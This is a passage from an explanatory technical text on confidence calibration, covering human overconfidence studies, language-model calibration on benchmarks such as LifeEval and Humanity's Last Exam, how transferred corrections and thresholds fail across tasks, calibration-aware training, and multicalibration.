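Comparisons between question sets that nobody filtered for difficulty are more informative, and Gigerenzer and colleagues discuss several. In a 1988 experiment by Gideon Keren, people identified letters shown for a shorter or longer time. Accuracy was 63.5% with the shorter time and 77.2% with the longer, and overconfidence was not significantly different from zero in either case. In a 1987 study by Ronis and Yates, people were more overconfident on general-knowledge questions than on predictions of basketball games, although the predictions were harder. Nobody can choose games for their surprising results before they are played. These findings support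 selection as the explanation. However, Keren's participants were considerably underconfident on an easy visual task, and Gigerenzer and colleagues concede that their theory can't account for this.

After every 50 questions, the students also estimated how many they had answered correctly. On the selected set, their estimates were too low by only about one answer on average, which Gigerenzer and colleagues take as evidence that people know how hard quizzes are. On the city pairs, their estimates were too low by about nine. These figures imply average estimates of roughly 25 out of 50 on the selected set and 27 on the city pairs, although accuracy differed by 19 percentage points. The estimates on the selected set may therefore have been accurate largely because students expected to get about half of any quiz right. In the second experiment, the estimates differed more, rising from 52.0% to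 63.5% while accuracy rose from 56.2% to 75.3%. They still rose less than accuracy did, as regression predicts.

### Replies from other psychologists

Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky objected in 1992 that people can be overconfident even when questions are chosen at random. They asked people to compare randomly chosen pairs of American states and found overconfidence, especially about high-school graduation rates. They argued that people pay too much attention to how strong the evidence looks and too little to how reliable it is. Daniel Kahneman and Tversky used this result in 1996 to argue that the selection of questions could not fully explain overconfidence.

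The selection account can explain this. Gigerenzer and colleagues expect calibration only if the sample is representative and people have learned how reliable their cues are, and few people have had much chance to learn which cues predict a state's graduation rate. But if poorly learned cues can explain any overconfidence on a random sample, the theory is hard to refute without a separate measure of what people have learned.

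In a 2000 review, Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Henrik Olsson favoured the selection explanation more. Pooling many experiments, they found average overconfidence near zero on representative samples of questions and clearly above zero on selected ones. They also argued that much of the hard-easy effect is a statistical artefact. For example, someone who gets every question right can't be overconfident, because confidence stops at 100%. Selection seems to explain much of the overconfidence in these experiments, though Griffin and Tversky's result shows that it can't explain all of it.

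### Language models and LifeEval

Michael and colleagues asked eleven language models for answers and confidence on six question sets. The averages below give each model equal weight.

| Question set | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 96.2% | 91.0% |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 94.4% | 82.0% |
| BoolQ (true or false) | 82.0% | 92.4% |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 58.6% | 84.0% |
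| LifeEval (age at death) | 53.4% | 60.6% |
| HaluEval (judging supplied answers) | 52.1% | 68.9% |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the other four.

Difficulty also depends on the model. Seven models solved fewer than half of the logic puzzles and were overconfident by 26 to 55 points. The other four solved more than 95%. Three were overconfident by less than 5 points, and OpenAI's o3 was underconfident by 15. These figures come from 86 of the original 230 puzzles, because Michael and colleagues kept only those that all eleven models had answered in a usable format. This selection could also have changed the difficulty of the set.

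The six sets differ in much more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. They give the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. US actuarial tables supply the true probability for any guess. For the 1-year range, mean confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, mean confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

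In the regression formula, a line through these two points has b = 0.56 and m = 66%. When the true probability falls by 10 points, confidence falls by less than 6 points, so the models adjusted too little. Selection is an unlikely explanation, because nobody chose people for having died at surprising ages, and the prompt states the range that makes the question hard or easy.

Some adjusted much more than others. Michael and colleagues compared five models marketed as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with six chat models:

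| LifeEval result | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Mean confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Increase in overconfidence per unit of difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Correlation between confidence and true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |

The fourth row is roughly 1 − b, so a value of 1 means that confidence doesn't vary with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, while DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest value, at 0.053. The reasoning and chat models were almost equally accurate, so the reasoning models' advantage lies in their confidence. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study counts as a chat model, scored 0.19, close to the average for reasoning models.

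Memorisation could explain part of the difference, because the actuarial tables are public. Another language model, used as a judge, found strong evidence that DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had used specific values from the tables in about 71% of their answers. But memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because the judge found almost no such evidence for Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that still scored 0.18. The results show that the effect can vary a lot between models, but not how large it is in the newest ones, because all eleven models date from 2025 or earlier.

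### What a filter does to a calibrated model

LifeEval varies difficulty openly, but many benchmarks get their difficulty by filtering questions. A well-known example is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions that the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Contributors tried each question on several leading models before submitting it. A short-answer question went forward only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than random guessing. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed, and human experts then reviewed those questions and chose the final set.

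Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with a confidence of 0.8 and gets 800 right, so it is calibrated at this level. If the filter keeps only the questions that a second model got wrong, it might leave 80 of the 800 questions that the first model got right and 120 of the 200 that it got wrong. The first model's accuracy on these 200 questions is 40%, although its answers and its confidence of 0.8 have not changed.

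The filter works because the two models tend to fail on the same questions. In terms of the covariance formula, the questions that become more common are the ones the first model gets wrong. If the second model's errors were unrelated to the first's, the first model's accuracy would stay at 80%. If the filter used the first model's own answers, it would keep only the questions that model got wrong, and accuracy would be zero at every level of confidence.

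This filter keeps 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, so it divides the odds of a correct answer by six. At a confidence of 0.8, the odds fall from 4:1 to 4:6. The table applies the same rates to other confidence levels and shows the opposite filter, which keeps only the questions the second model got right.

| Confidence | Accuracy on questions the second model missed | Accuracy on questions it got right |
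|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.77 |

The same calibrated model is overconfident on one half of the divided question set and underconfident on the other. Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = −ln 6 ≈ −1.79 would exactly correct its confidence on the missed questions, but the corrected model would then be underconfident on the original questions, as in the algebra and law example.

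A filter like this also concentrates mistakes in the answer key, because models will usually "fail" a question whose official answer is wrong. If 5% of 70,000 submitted questions had a wrong key and nearly all of these passed the filter, they would make up about 3,500 of the 13,000 questions that passed, or 27%, before human review. This may partly explain why a July 2025 investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. When the key is wrong, a model that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident.

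### Calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam

The exam's published results use root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. It gives large gaps more weight than ECE does, so the two are not interchangeable. GPT-4o had an accuracy of 2.7% and a calibration error of 89%, and o1 had 8.0% and 83%. GPT-5, released after the exam, had 25.3% and 50%.

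The creators say that low accuracy is partly a result of the filtering. The example above shows that the same applies to calibration error. How much of the error can a filter explain? If it keeps wrong answers k times as often as right ones, the largest gap it can open at any confidence level of a calibrated model is

(√k − 1) / (√k + 1)

For k = 6 this is 0.42. An error of 0.89 would require k to be about 300. That is plausible for a model whose own failures helped to choose the questions, since the filter removes nearly everything it gets right, but much less plausible for a model that played no part in the filtering. Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *Humanity's Last Exam*, treats high calibration error combined with accuracy below 10% as strong evidence that models confabulate, or make up answers. For models involved in the filtering, this evidence is weaker than it looks, because even a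 model that was calibrated on ordinary questions would do badly on the filtered ones.

Even when questions have been selected, a model could recognise that one about a small bone in a hummingbird's tail is unusually obscure, and lower its confidence. *Humanity's Last Exam*, an encyclopedia entry, reproduces leaderboard results from May 2026 which suggest that models differ a lot in how well they do this. Two models have almost the same accuracy, 46.50% and 46.44%, but their calibration errors are 20 and 51. The one with the error of 51, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, did little better than a model that always claimed certainty, which would have an error of about 54 at that accuracy. The highest-scoring model on the leaderboard has an accuracy of 54.80% and a calibration error of 39.

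Because the two models are equally accurate on the same questions, neither accuracy nor the difficulty of the exam can explain the difference between them. But the model with the lower error isn't necessarily better calibrated elsewhere, since a model that always reported a confidence of 0.5 would have an error of only about 4 on this exam.

The filter should also matter less as models improve, because it selected questions that older models failed. On HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions released in September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 gets 80.2% right. At that accuracy, even a model that gave 100% confidence on every answer would have a calibration error of about 20, the same as the better of the two models above.

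## What happens when calibration is carried to another task

Developers often have graded answers for one task and a product built for another, so they are tempted to reuse what worked on the graded task. This could be the model's raw confidence, a correction fitted on labelled examples, the confidence threshold above which the system answers without human involvement, or training that rewards calibrated confidence. The covariance formula gives no reason to expect any of these to keep working when the questions change, but only experiments can show how much worse they work.

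In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues found that classifiers became worse calibrated as the test data moved further from the training data. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained a scorer to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. On new tasks, the scorer still ranked questions fairly well, but its probabilities were often off. Newer work also finds that ranking tends to degrade less than the accuracy of the probabilities when the task changes.

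### Raw confidence

Shen tested eleven small open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on two multiple-choice sets. ARC-Challenge contains grade-school science questions. The wrong options in TruthfulQA repeat common misconceptions, so its questions were selected for difficulty, much like those in Humanity's Last Exam. Each model gave a letter and a whole-number confidence from 0 to 100. The correct option came first in all 817 TruthfulQA questions, so a model that always picked the first option would have scored 100%. Shen shuffled the options before testing, which lowered that score to 24.8%.

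Median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for all 22 pairs of model and task, while accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%, so calibration error depended mostly on accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 87.9% on ARC to 69.2% on TruthfulQA, and its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.043 to 0.211. Larger models had lower ECE only because their accuracy was closer to their stated confidence, which hardly varied.

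Other kinds of confidence score have the same problem. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) compares ten ways of measuring confidence on eleven models. The table shows four of these measures on SciQ and on PopQA, which asks about people, places and works, many of them obscure.

| Confidence score | ECE, SciQ | ECE, PopQA | AUROC, SciQ | AUROC, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
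| Stated confidence | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Token probability | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| P(True) | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Trained classifier | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

The first three scores had two to five times as much ECE on PopQA as on SciQ, but they ranked right answers above wrong ones at least as well. The fourth score comes from a classifier that takes the model's internal state as input. Its ECE stayed about the same, but Xia and colleagues had trained the classifier on labelled answers to questions from these datasets, so this isn't evidence that it would transfer to a new dataset.

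Rewording the instruction is a much smaller change than switching to a new task. Xia and colleagues kept the questions fixed, tried ten instructions, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and measured how much confidence varied when the answer kept its meaning. On SciQ, the standard deviation across wordings averaged 1 percentage point for stated confidence, 6 for token probability and 11 for the trained classifier. Kim and Kang found much larger prompt effects, probably because they replaced all the text before the answer.

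Low variation is not always a good sign. Stated confidence on SciQ also hardly changed when the model gave an answer with a different meaning. It differed by only about 3 points more between such answers than between equivalent ones. A score that varies this little between answers mostly reflects the question. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues showed that a score based only on the difficulty of each question can have an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83.

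### Fitted corrections

If a model's raw confidence stays the same across tasks while its accuracy changes, the correction has to change with the task. Shen fitted temperatures on 200 labelled questions from each set. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best temperature was 0.97 on ARC, which is almost no correction, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. A temperature of 8.94 lowers a confidence of 0.95 to 0.58. On ARC, where the model is well calibrated and right 88% of the time, that would make it severely underconfident. For Google's Gemma3-4B, the best temperatures were 3.24 on ARC and 57.8 on TruthfulQA.

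Shen also compared corrections of different scope on 14 of the pairs. On the other eight, accuracy was so low that temperature scaling could reduce the calibration error but not calibrate the model.

| Temperatures fitted | Mean test ECE |
|---|---|
| One for everything | 0.157 |
| One per task | 0.155 |
| One per model and task | 0.072 |

Without any correction, the mean ECE of these 14 pairs is 0.224, so a single shared temperature removes some of the error. Fitting one temperature per task barely reduces it further, because the models differ too much in accuracy for one temperature to suit them all. Shen credits the final drop to knowing the model, but the table can't establish that, because the last row uses a separate temperature for each model on each task, and Shen reports no version with one temperature per model shared across tasks. The results therefore support fitting a correction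 for each pair, but don't show how much of the gain comes from the model alone. The temperatures for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma3-4B suggest that one shared across tasks would do badly for those two models.

A correction can transfer well from one task to another even when the reverse transfer works badly. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) fitted corrections on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and on GSMHard, which has similar problems with larger numbers. They measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the final answer. The table shows the change in ECE when they applied each correction to the other set, so negative numbers are improvements.

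| Model | Fitted on | Applied to | Isotonic regression | Platt or temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | GSMHard | −0.209 | −0.083 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSMHard | GSM8K | +0.189 | +0.213 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | GSMHard | −0.034 | −0.054 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSMHard | GSM8K | +0.242 | −0.011 |

A simple model explains most of this asymmetry. Suppose raw confidence is close to 1 for every answer, and the correction replaces it with s, the accuracy on the set used for fitting. If accuracy on the new set is t, the calibration error is 1 − t before the correction and |s − t| after it. When the new set is harder, s lies between t and 1, so the correction always helps, though it doesn't go far enough. When the new set is easier, the correction helps only if

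t − s < 1 − t, or equivalently s > 2t − 1

Llama-3.1-8B gets 82% of GSM8K right, so a correction from a harder dataset would help on GSM8K only if the model's accuracy on the harder dataset were above about 65%. Its accuracy on GSMHard is 35%, so a correction from GSMHard should not help. This rule correctly predicts the direction of seven of the eight changes in the table.

Even the successful transfers left large calibration errors. An isotonic correction fitted on GSM8K lowered Llama's ECE on GSMHard from 0.622 to about 0.41, while one fitted on GSMHard itself lowered it to 0.064. Ma and colleagues also found that as few as 50 labelled examples from the target set substantially improved calibration, so labelling a small new sample may be a better use of effort than transferring an old correction.

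The simple rule does not hold when the model changes too. Applying Qwen's GSM8K correction to Llama on the same questions raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.458 with isotonic regression and 0.658 with temperature scaling, while applying Llama's correction to Qwen made almost no difference. This is probably because the same answer probability corresponds to different accuracy in different models. Qwen's answer probabilities are almost always very close to 1, so its correction was fitted on few lower values.

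A model can need opposite corrections on different tasks. *Zuse* describes three models that choose among fixed options and return a probability for each. The largest was overconfident by 9 percentage points on one source of questions and underconfident by 7 on another. All three models were overconfident on knowledge questions and underconfident when judging whether sentences were grammatical. The best temperature ranged from about 0.25 to 2.5, depending on the source. On a two-option question, the lowest would change a confidence of 0.75 to 0.99, and the highest would change it to 0.61. The developer's single fitted temperature reduced error on only 7 of the 11 sources.

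Changing the language affected calibration far less than changing the task. On matched reading and topic questions in 26 European languages, the largest model's gap between confidence and accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.015 across languages, and chance alone would produce about 0.014. The developer had trained these models for European languages, so the result may not extend to others. The results also come from single training runs, and the developer used the same questions to choose between models. But the contrast between tasks and languages is large and appears at all three model sizes.

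Pooling the sources hid much of the miscalibration. The largest model's ECE was 0.016 over all questions but averaged 0.035 within sources, because overconfidence on some sources cancelled underconfidence on others.

### Corrections that partly transfer

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* tests a correction that needs no graded answers. Zollo, Wang and Zemel draw two answers to each question and record whether they agree. They then use isotonic regression to map a confidence score to the rate of agreement, which stands in for accuracy. They apply this to token probabilities and to a new score trained to predict agreement from the model's internal state. The table gives the average ECE when the fitting and test questions came from the same set and when they came from different sets.

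| Score | Maths, same set | Maths, different set | Question answering, same set | Question answering, different set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, uncorrected | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| Token probability, corrected | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Learned score, corrected | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 |

On question answering, both corrections kept much of their benefit on a different set. On maths, correcting the token probabilities with the wrong set was worse than not correcting them, and the learned score was only slightly better than no correction. On the original sets, the learned score was no better than corrected token probabilities, so a developer who tested only on those sets would have had no reason to prefer it. When only the language of the maths problems changed, both methods worked well, reducing ECE from 0.135 to about 0.08. The method's formal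 guarantee covers agreement between answers, not correctness, and it no longer holds once the questions change.

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of real shifts, including new scanners for mammograms, new stains for tissue samples and new locations for wildlife cameras. The researchers trained 420 models for eight tasks. Classifiers built on foundation models (large models already trained on broad collections of images) were better calibrated after the shift than classifiers trained from scratch, whatever correction the researchers used. Averaging the predictions of several models also improved calibration.

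For single models, the most reliable correction used images unrelated to the task. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures to the calibration data, equal in number to about 10% of the original images, and then fitted an ordinary temperature. This did at least as well under shift as a more complicated method designed for it. A texture has no correct label in a mammogram task, so the extra images probably help by pushing the fitted correction towards lower confidence. That would also explain why calibration often got worse on the original kind of data. When the researchers averaged several models, adding textures often made calibration worse on the shifted data too.

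### Decision thresholds

Many systems use confidence only to decide whether to answer a question or refer it to a person, which requires a threshold. Shen tested whether a threshold set on ARC would work on TruthfulQA. The target was an error rate of at most 20% among answered questions, and all five models tested exceeded it. The table also shows the results after Shen corrected the confidence with a separate temperature for each task before applying the ARC threshold.

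| Model | Share answered | Error above the 20% limit | Share answered, corrected | Error above the limit, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.8% | 1.3 points | 100% | 1.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8% | 10.8 points | 100% | 10.8 points |
| Gemma3-12B | 99.4% | 12.6 points | 34.8% | 0.9 points |
| Llama3.1-8B | 95.9% | 29.6 points | 97.9% | 29.9 points |
| Gemma3-4B | 14.4% | 30.6 points | 0% | No answers |

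Four of the thresholds let through nearly every question on TruthfulQA. They were low because these models could meet the limit on ARC while answering almost every question, and the models' confidence did not fall much on TruthfulQA. Gemma3-4B answered only 14% of the TruthfulQA questions and still got half of those wrong.

The correction worked for Gemma3-12B, which then answered far fewer questions, but it did not help Llama3.1-8B. A threshold keeps the answers with the highest confidence. A strictly increasing correction leaves their order unchanged, so a different threshold could have selected the same answers before the correction. The available combinations of error rate and share answered are therefore the same. Llama3.1-8B was right on 50.7% of TruthfulQA and had an AUROC of 0.519, so its right and wrong answers were mixed almost evenly at all levels of confidence. About half its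 answers would be wrong at nearly any threshold. Isotonic regression doesn't help either, since it can't reverse the ranking.

Shen then set thresholds separately for each pair of model and task and asked which ones could earn a certificate. This was a guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the error rate would stay below a limit on further questions from the same distribution. It used a binomial bound and 200 labelled questions per pair. At a limit of 20%, three of the 22 pairs qualified:

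| Model and task | Share answered | Error on test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B on ARC | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B on ARC | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

None did at a limit of 10%. Some of these refusals were due more to the small samples than to the models. Qwen2.5-14B was wrong on only 8.1% of the ARC test questions it answered, but 200 labelled questions were too few to guarantee an error rate below 10%.

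A threshold can fail to transfer even between two parts of the same benchmark. *Zuse* reports that a threshold chosen for 5% error on one part of an English test collection gave 8.9% error on the other. A threshold chosen the same way on the second part gave 2.4% error on the first, but the system answered only 61% of the questions.

### How post-training changes calibration

Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, may worsen the model's calibration even if the questions stay the same. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares six open models before and after this step on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. When both versions received the same plain prompt, average ECE was 0.062 for the base models and 0.193 for the assistants. It rose to 0.220 when the assistants received the questions in their usual chat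 format, so most of the increase in ECE came from the training. Accuracy improved at both steps.

The chat format matters more when the evaluator asks a model how confident it is in an answer. In the same experiments, identical answers appeared either as the assistant's own message or as the user's. Confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the assistant's, on average by 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with stated percentages and 27 with verbal phrases. Presenting the answer as the user's is a simple way to reduce overconfidence, although it does not change the underlying model.

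One explanation is that next-token prediction is trained with a proper scoring rule, which rewards calibration, while post-training often rewards something else, such as human approval or correct final answers. Nakkiran and colleagues add that even a base model can adjust how often it gives a certain answer only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give that answer. This is plausible for a one-word reply to a factual question, but much less so when the answer depends on a long calculation the model has yet to write. That may be why reasoning before answering also breaks calibration.

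Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, can make overconfidence worse. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B on maths with a reward for correct answers only. Average confidence rose during training, and measured overconfidence on a set of competition problems rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Rewarding only correctness does not reward a model for lowering its confidence when it is likely to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues (2025), cited by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, argue that benchmarks create a similar incentive, because most give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing is always the better strategy.

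The choice of reward strongly affects calibration. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares several rewards on small models. Rewarding only correctness produced the most overconfidence, while rewards that included the Brier score produced good calibration on held-out maths problems. The ordering was similar for other models and datasets. Post-training therefore doesn't have to damage calibration. The next question is whether a model trained to be calibrated on one task stays calibrated on others.

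### Training for calibration

The best evidence for transfer comes from *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026), in which a model gives two confidence scores. It gives the first before any reasoning, and the reward compares that score with the share of the model's attempts at the problem that succeed. It gives the second after answering, and the reward compares that score with whether the answer is correct. Both comparisons use squared error, like the Brier score. A separate reward for correct answers prevents the model from doing well by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

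Finlay and colleagues trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 maths problems. They then tested the second score on new maths problems and on three sets from other fields: GPQA, the trivia set TriviaQA, and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen because earlier models tended to get them wrong. The table gives ECE.

| Model and training | Maths | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
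|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, correctness reward only | 0.211 | 0.609 | 0.317 | 0.789 |
| 7B, CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.093 | 0.082 | 0.296 |
| 30B, correctness reward only | 0.162 | 0.400 | 0.418 | 0.942 |
| 30B, CALIBER | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |

The 30B model's accuracy was 81.7% on maths and 58.0% on GPQA. ECE is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so the model's ECE on the two sets implies that its average confidence fell by at least 19 percentage points. The model had learned to give lower confidence on harder questions, even in fields where it had no calibration training. A correction fitted on the maths problems could not do this unless the raw confidence already differed between the two sets.

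Much of this gain doesn't depend on asking the model for its confidence twice. A simpler method, which adds a Brier-score reward for a single confidence estimate given after the answer, reduced the 7B model's ECE on GPQA from 0.609 to 0.149. Finlay and colleagues' method reduced it to 0.093. Their method also had the lowest ECE and Brier score of all the methods on GPQA and TriviaQA at both model sizes, although some others were slightly better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

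Calibration transferred only partly to SimpleQA, where both models answered only about 5% of questions correctly. The 30B model's average confidence was roughly 45% with CALIBER, compared with 99% when training rewarded correctness alone. That is a large improvement, but the probabilities were still far too high to rely on. At this size, a competing method had a slightly lower ECE than CALIBER, 0.374, but was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

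Good calibration on the training task was also a poor guide to which model would transfer best. In one experiment, Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, so that the first score predicted a single answer and the second predicted the overall success rate. On maths, the swapped version of the 7B model had a slightly lower ECE than the original, 0.024 compared with 0.028. Its ECE was higher than the original's on all three other sets, reaching 0.529 on SimpleQA compared with 0.296.

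## Multicalibration: calibration within many groups at once

Temperature scaling and similar corrections cannot fix the algebra and law example because the model gives both subjects the same confidence, but a correction that also used the subject could. Multicalibration extends this idea to a large collection of groups, which may overlap, and requires approximate calibration within every group.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration as a standard of fairness. In one of its examples, a lender predicts who will repay a mortgage. If most people in some community are unlikely to repay, an algorithm could give everyone there the same low probability. Its predictions might be calibrated for the community as a whole, but the lender would turn away the members who would have repaid.

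### How it differs from weaker conditions

Write g(X) = 1 if a question X belongs to group g, and 0 if it doesn't. A predictor f is perfectly multicalibrated on a collection of groups if

E[Y | f(X) = v, g(X) = 1] = v, for every group g in the collection and every value v

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues allow an error of up to α at each confidence level. Because some levels contain very few cases, they also let a share α of each group exceed this limit. The table compares multicalibration with three weaker conditions.

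| Condition | What must match | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Confidence and accuracy at each level, over all questions | Opposite errors on algebra and law |
| Calibration on disjoint groups | The same, within groups that do not overlap | Errors in a group that cuts across the others |
| Multiaccuracy | Average confidence and overall accuracy in each group | Opposite errors at different confidence levels |
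| Multicalibration | Confidence and accuracy at each level in each group | Errors in groups outside the collection |

A predictor can be multiaccurate even if its confidence in every answer is far off. Suppose every answer in a group has a 50% chance of being correct, and a predictor gives half of them 100% confidence and the other half 0%. Its average confidence is right, so it is multiaccurate on this group, but every individual confidence is off by 50 percentage points.

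Multicalibration gets stricter as the collection of groups grows. If every question were its own group, the only multicalibrated predictor would be the true probability η(x), which cannot be determined from a finite sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore limit the collection to reasonably large groups that a simple computation can identify from the available data, such as all combinations of four attributes.

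### The patching algorithm

A developer can multicalibrate an existing confidence score without changing the model. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, describe a version that always fixes the largest error first:

1. For every group and every confidence level v, measure the accuracy u of the answers there, and their share s of all answers.
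2. Pick the combination of group and level with the largest s(v − u)².
3. Change the confidence of those answers from v to u.
4. Repeat until the error in every group is below a chosen tolerance.

The original algorithm patches any combination whose error is large enough. In both versions, the developer scores a new answer by applying the same patches in the same order.

Each patch lowers the Brier score. Before the patch, the mean squared error of the affected answers is (v − u)² + u(1 − u), as in the decomposition of the Brier score. Afterwards it is u(1 − u). These answers make up a share s of the total, so the overall Brier score falls by s(v − u)². The score starts at 1 or less and cannot go below 0, so an algorithm that only makes patches that lower it by at least 0.001 must stop after at most 1,000 patches.

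This argument assumes that the algorithm knows the true accuracy in each combination. On a finite sample, a patch can fit noise and make predictions on new answers worse. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a predictor can be multicalibrated without raising its expected squared error by more than 6α. In simulations, though, *Multicalibration Boosting* found that more groups and finer confidence levels improved calibration but could slightly increase prediction error, especially when they split the data into many small cells. Stopping early limited this increase.

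### An example with overlapping groups

A hypothetical model gives 100 answers, each with 0.70 confidence. Some of the questions are about medicine, some are about law, and those about medical law belong to both groups.

| Questions | Answers | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine only | 30 | 27 | 0.90 |
| Law only | 30 | 18 | 0.60 |
| Medicine and law | 20 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Neither | 20 | 15 | 0.75 |

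The model is right 70 times, so it is calibrated overall. It correctly answers 74% of the questions in the medicine group and 56% of those in the law group. Correcting each group on its own would give medical law questions two different confidences, 0.74 and 0.56, and both would be too high.

The patching algorithm avoids this conflict by working in sequence. The collection here is medicine, law and the group of all questions.

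| Patch | Group and level | New confidence | Answers changed | Fall in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Law at 0.70 | 0.56 | 50 | 0.0098 |
| 2 | Medicine at 0.70 | 0.90 | 30 | 0.0120 |
| 3 | Medicine at 0.56 | 0.50 | 20 | 0.0007 |
| 4 | All questions at 0.70 | 0.75 | 20 | 0.0005 |
| 5 | Law at 0.56 | 0.60 | 30 | 0.0005 |

The second patch helps more than the first. At the start, medicine was only 4 points off on average, because high accuracy on ordinary medical questions offset low accuracy on medical law. The first patch moved medical law to a different confidence level, and the medicine answers still at 0.70 were then off by 20 points. After five patches, the Brier score has fallen from 0.2100 to 0.1865, and all four kinds of question have the right confidence, although medical law was never a separate group.

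Adding a group can make the final predictor worse, as Fedorova and colleagues show with a constructed example. In it, the largest available patch belongs to the new group and moves cases with very different probabilities to the same confidence level. The errors on those cases then cancel well enough to satisfy a loose tolerance, so the algorithm stops.

### Calibration under a whole family of shifts

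A calibrated predictor becomes miscalibrated under covariate shift when the density ratio w is correlated with correctness at some confidence level. Multicalibration rules out that correlation for every w that can be built from the groups. Suppose

w = a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + … + aₖgₖ

for some numbers a₁ to aₖ. If the predictor is multicalibrated on the source, then at every confidence level v

E_P[w(Y − v) | f = v] = Σ aⱼ E_P[gⱼ(Y − v) | f = v] = 0

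because each term on the right is zero. The left side is the covariance, so the predictor stays calibrated on the target. In the algebra and law example, w is 0.2 for algebra and 1.8 for law, which is 0.2 times the first group plus 1.8 times the second. A predictor multicalibrated on the two subjects is calibrated under this mix and under every other mix of the two, and its developer doesn't need to know the mix in advance.

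An approximate version also holds. If none of a₁ to aₖ is negative, the gap on the target at each level is a weighted average of the gaps within the groups, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. But the mix of questions within each subject must stay the same. If the law questions are mostly about shipping in deployment but were mostly about contracts in the calibration data, w varies within the law group and the argument fails.

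### Universal adaptability

The best-known theorem about multicalibration and shift, from *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022), concerns estimating the average outcome in a target population, such as its death rate, when outcomes are known only for a different source population. The standard method, propensity scoring, estimates the density ratio for each new target and reweights the source data by it. Kim and colleagues instead train one predictor on the source and average its predictions over people from the target.

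They call a predictor universally adaptable if this average is nearly as accurate as propensity scoring on any target. Choose a class of possible density ratios, and suppose the predictor's errors have an average product of at most α with every ratio in the class. Then for any target,

error of the average prediction ≤ error of the reweighted estimate + α + Δ

where Δ is the average distance between the true density ratio and a ratio in the class. If the class contains the true ratio, the error is at most α. The theorem assumes covariate shift.

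A developer could use this to estimate a language model's accuracy on a new mix of questions without grading any of the new answers, but it would not show that the individual confidences are calibrated. Kim and colleagues note that their theorem needs only multiaccuracy, and *HappyMap* (2023), which extends the result to prediction and uncertainty estimates, confirms this. Wu and colleagues describe the result as calibration carrying over to the target, which is also true but requires the stronger condition at each confidence level, as in the derivation above.

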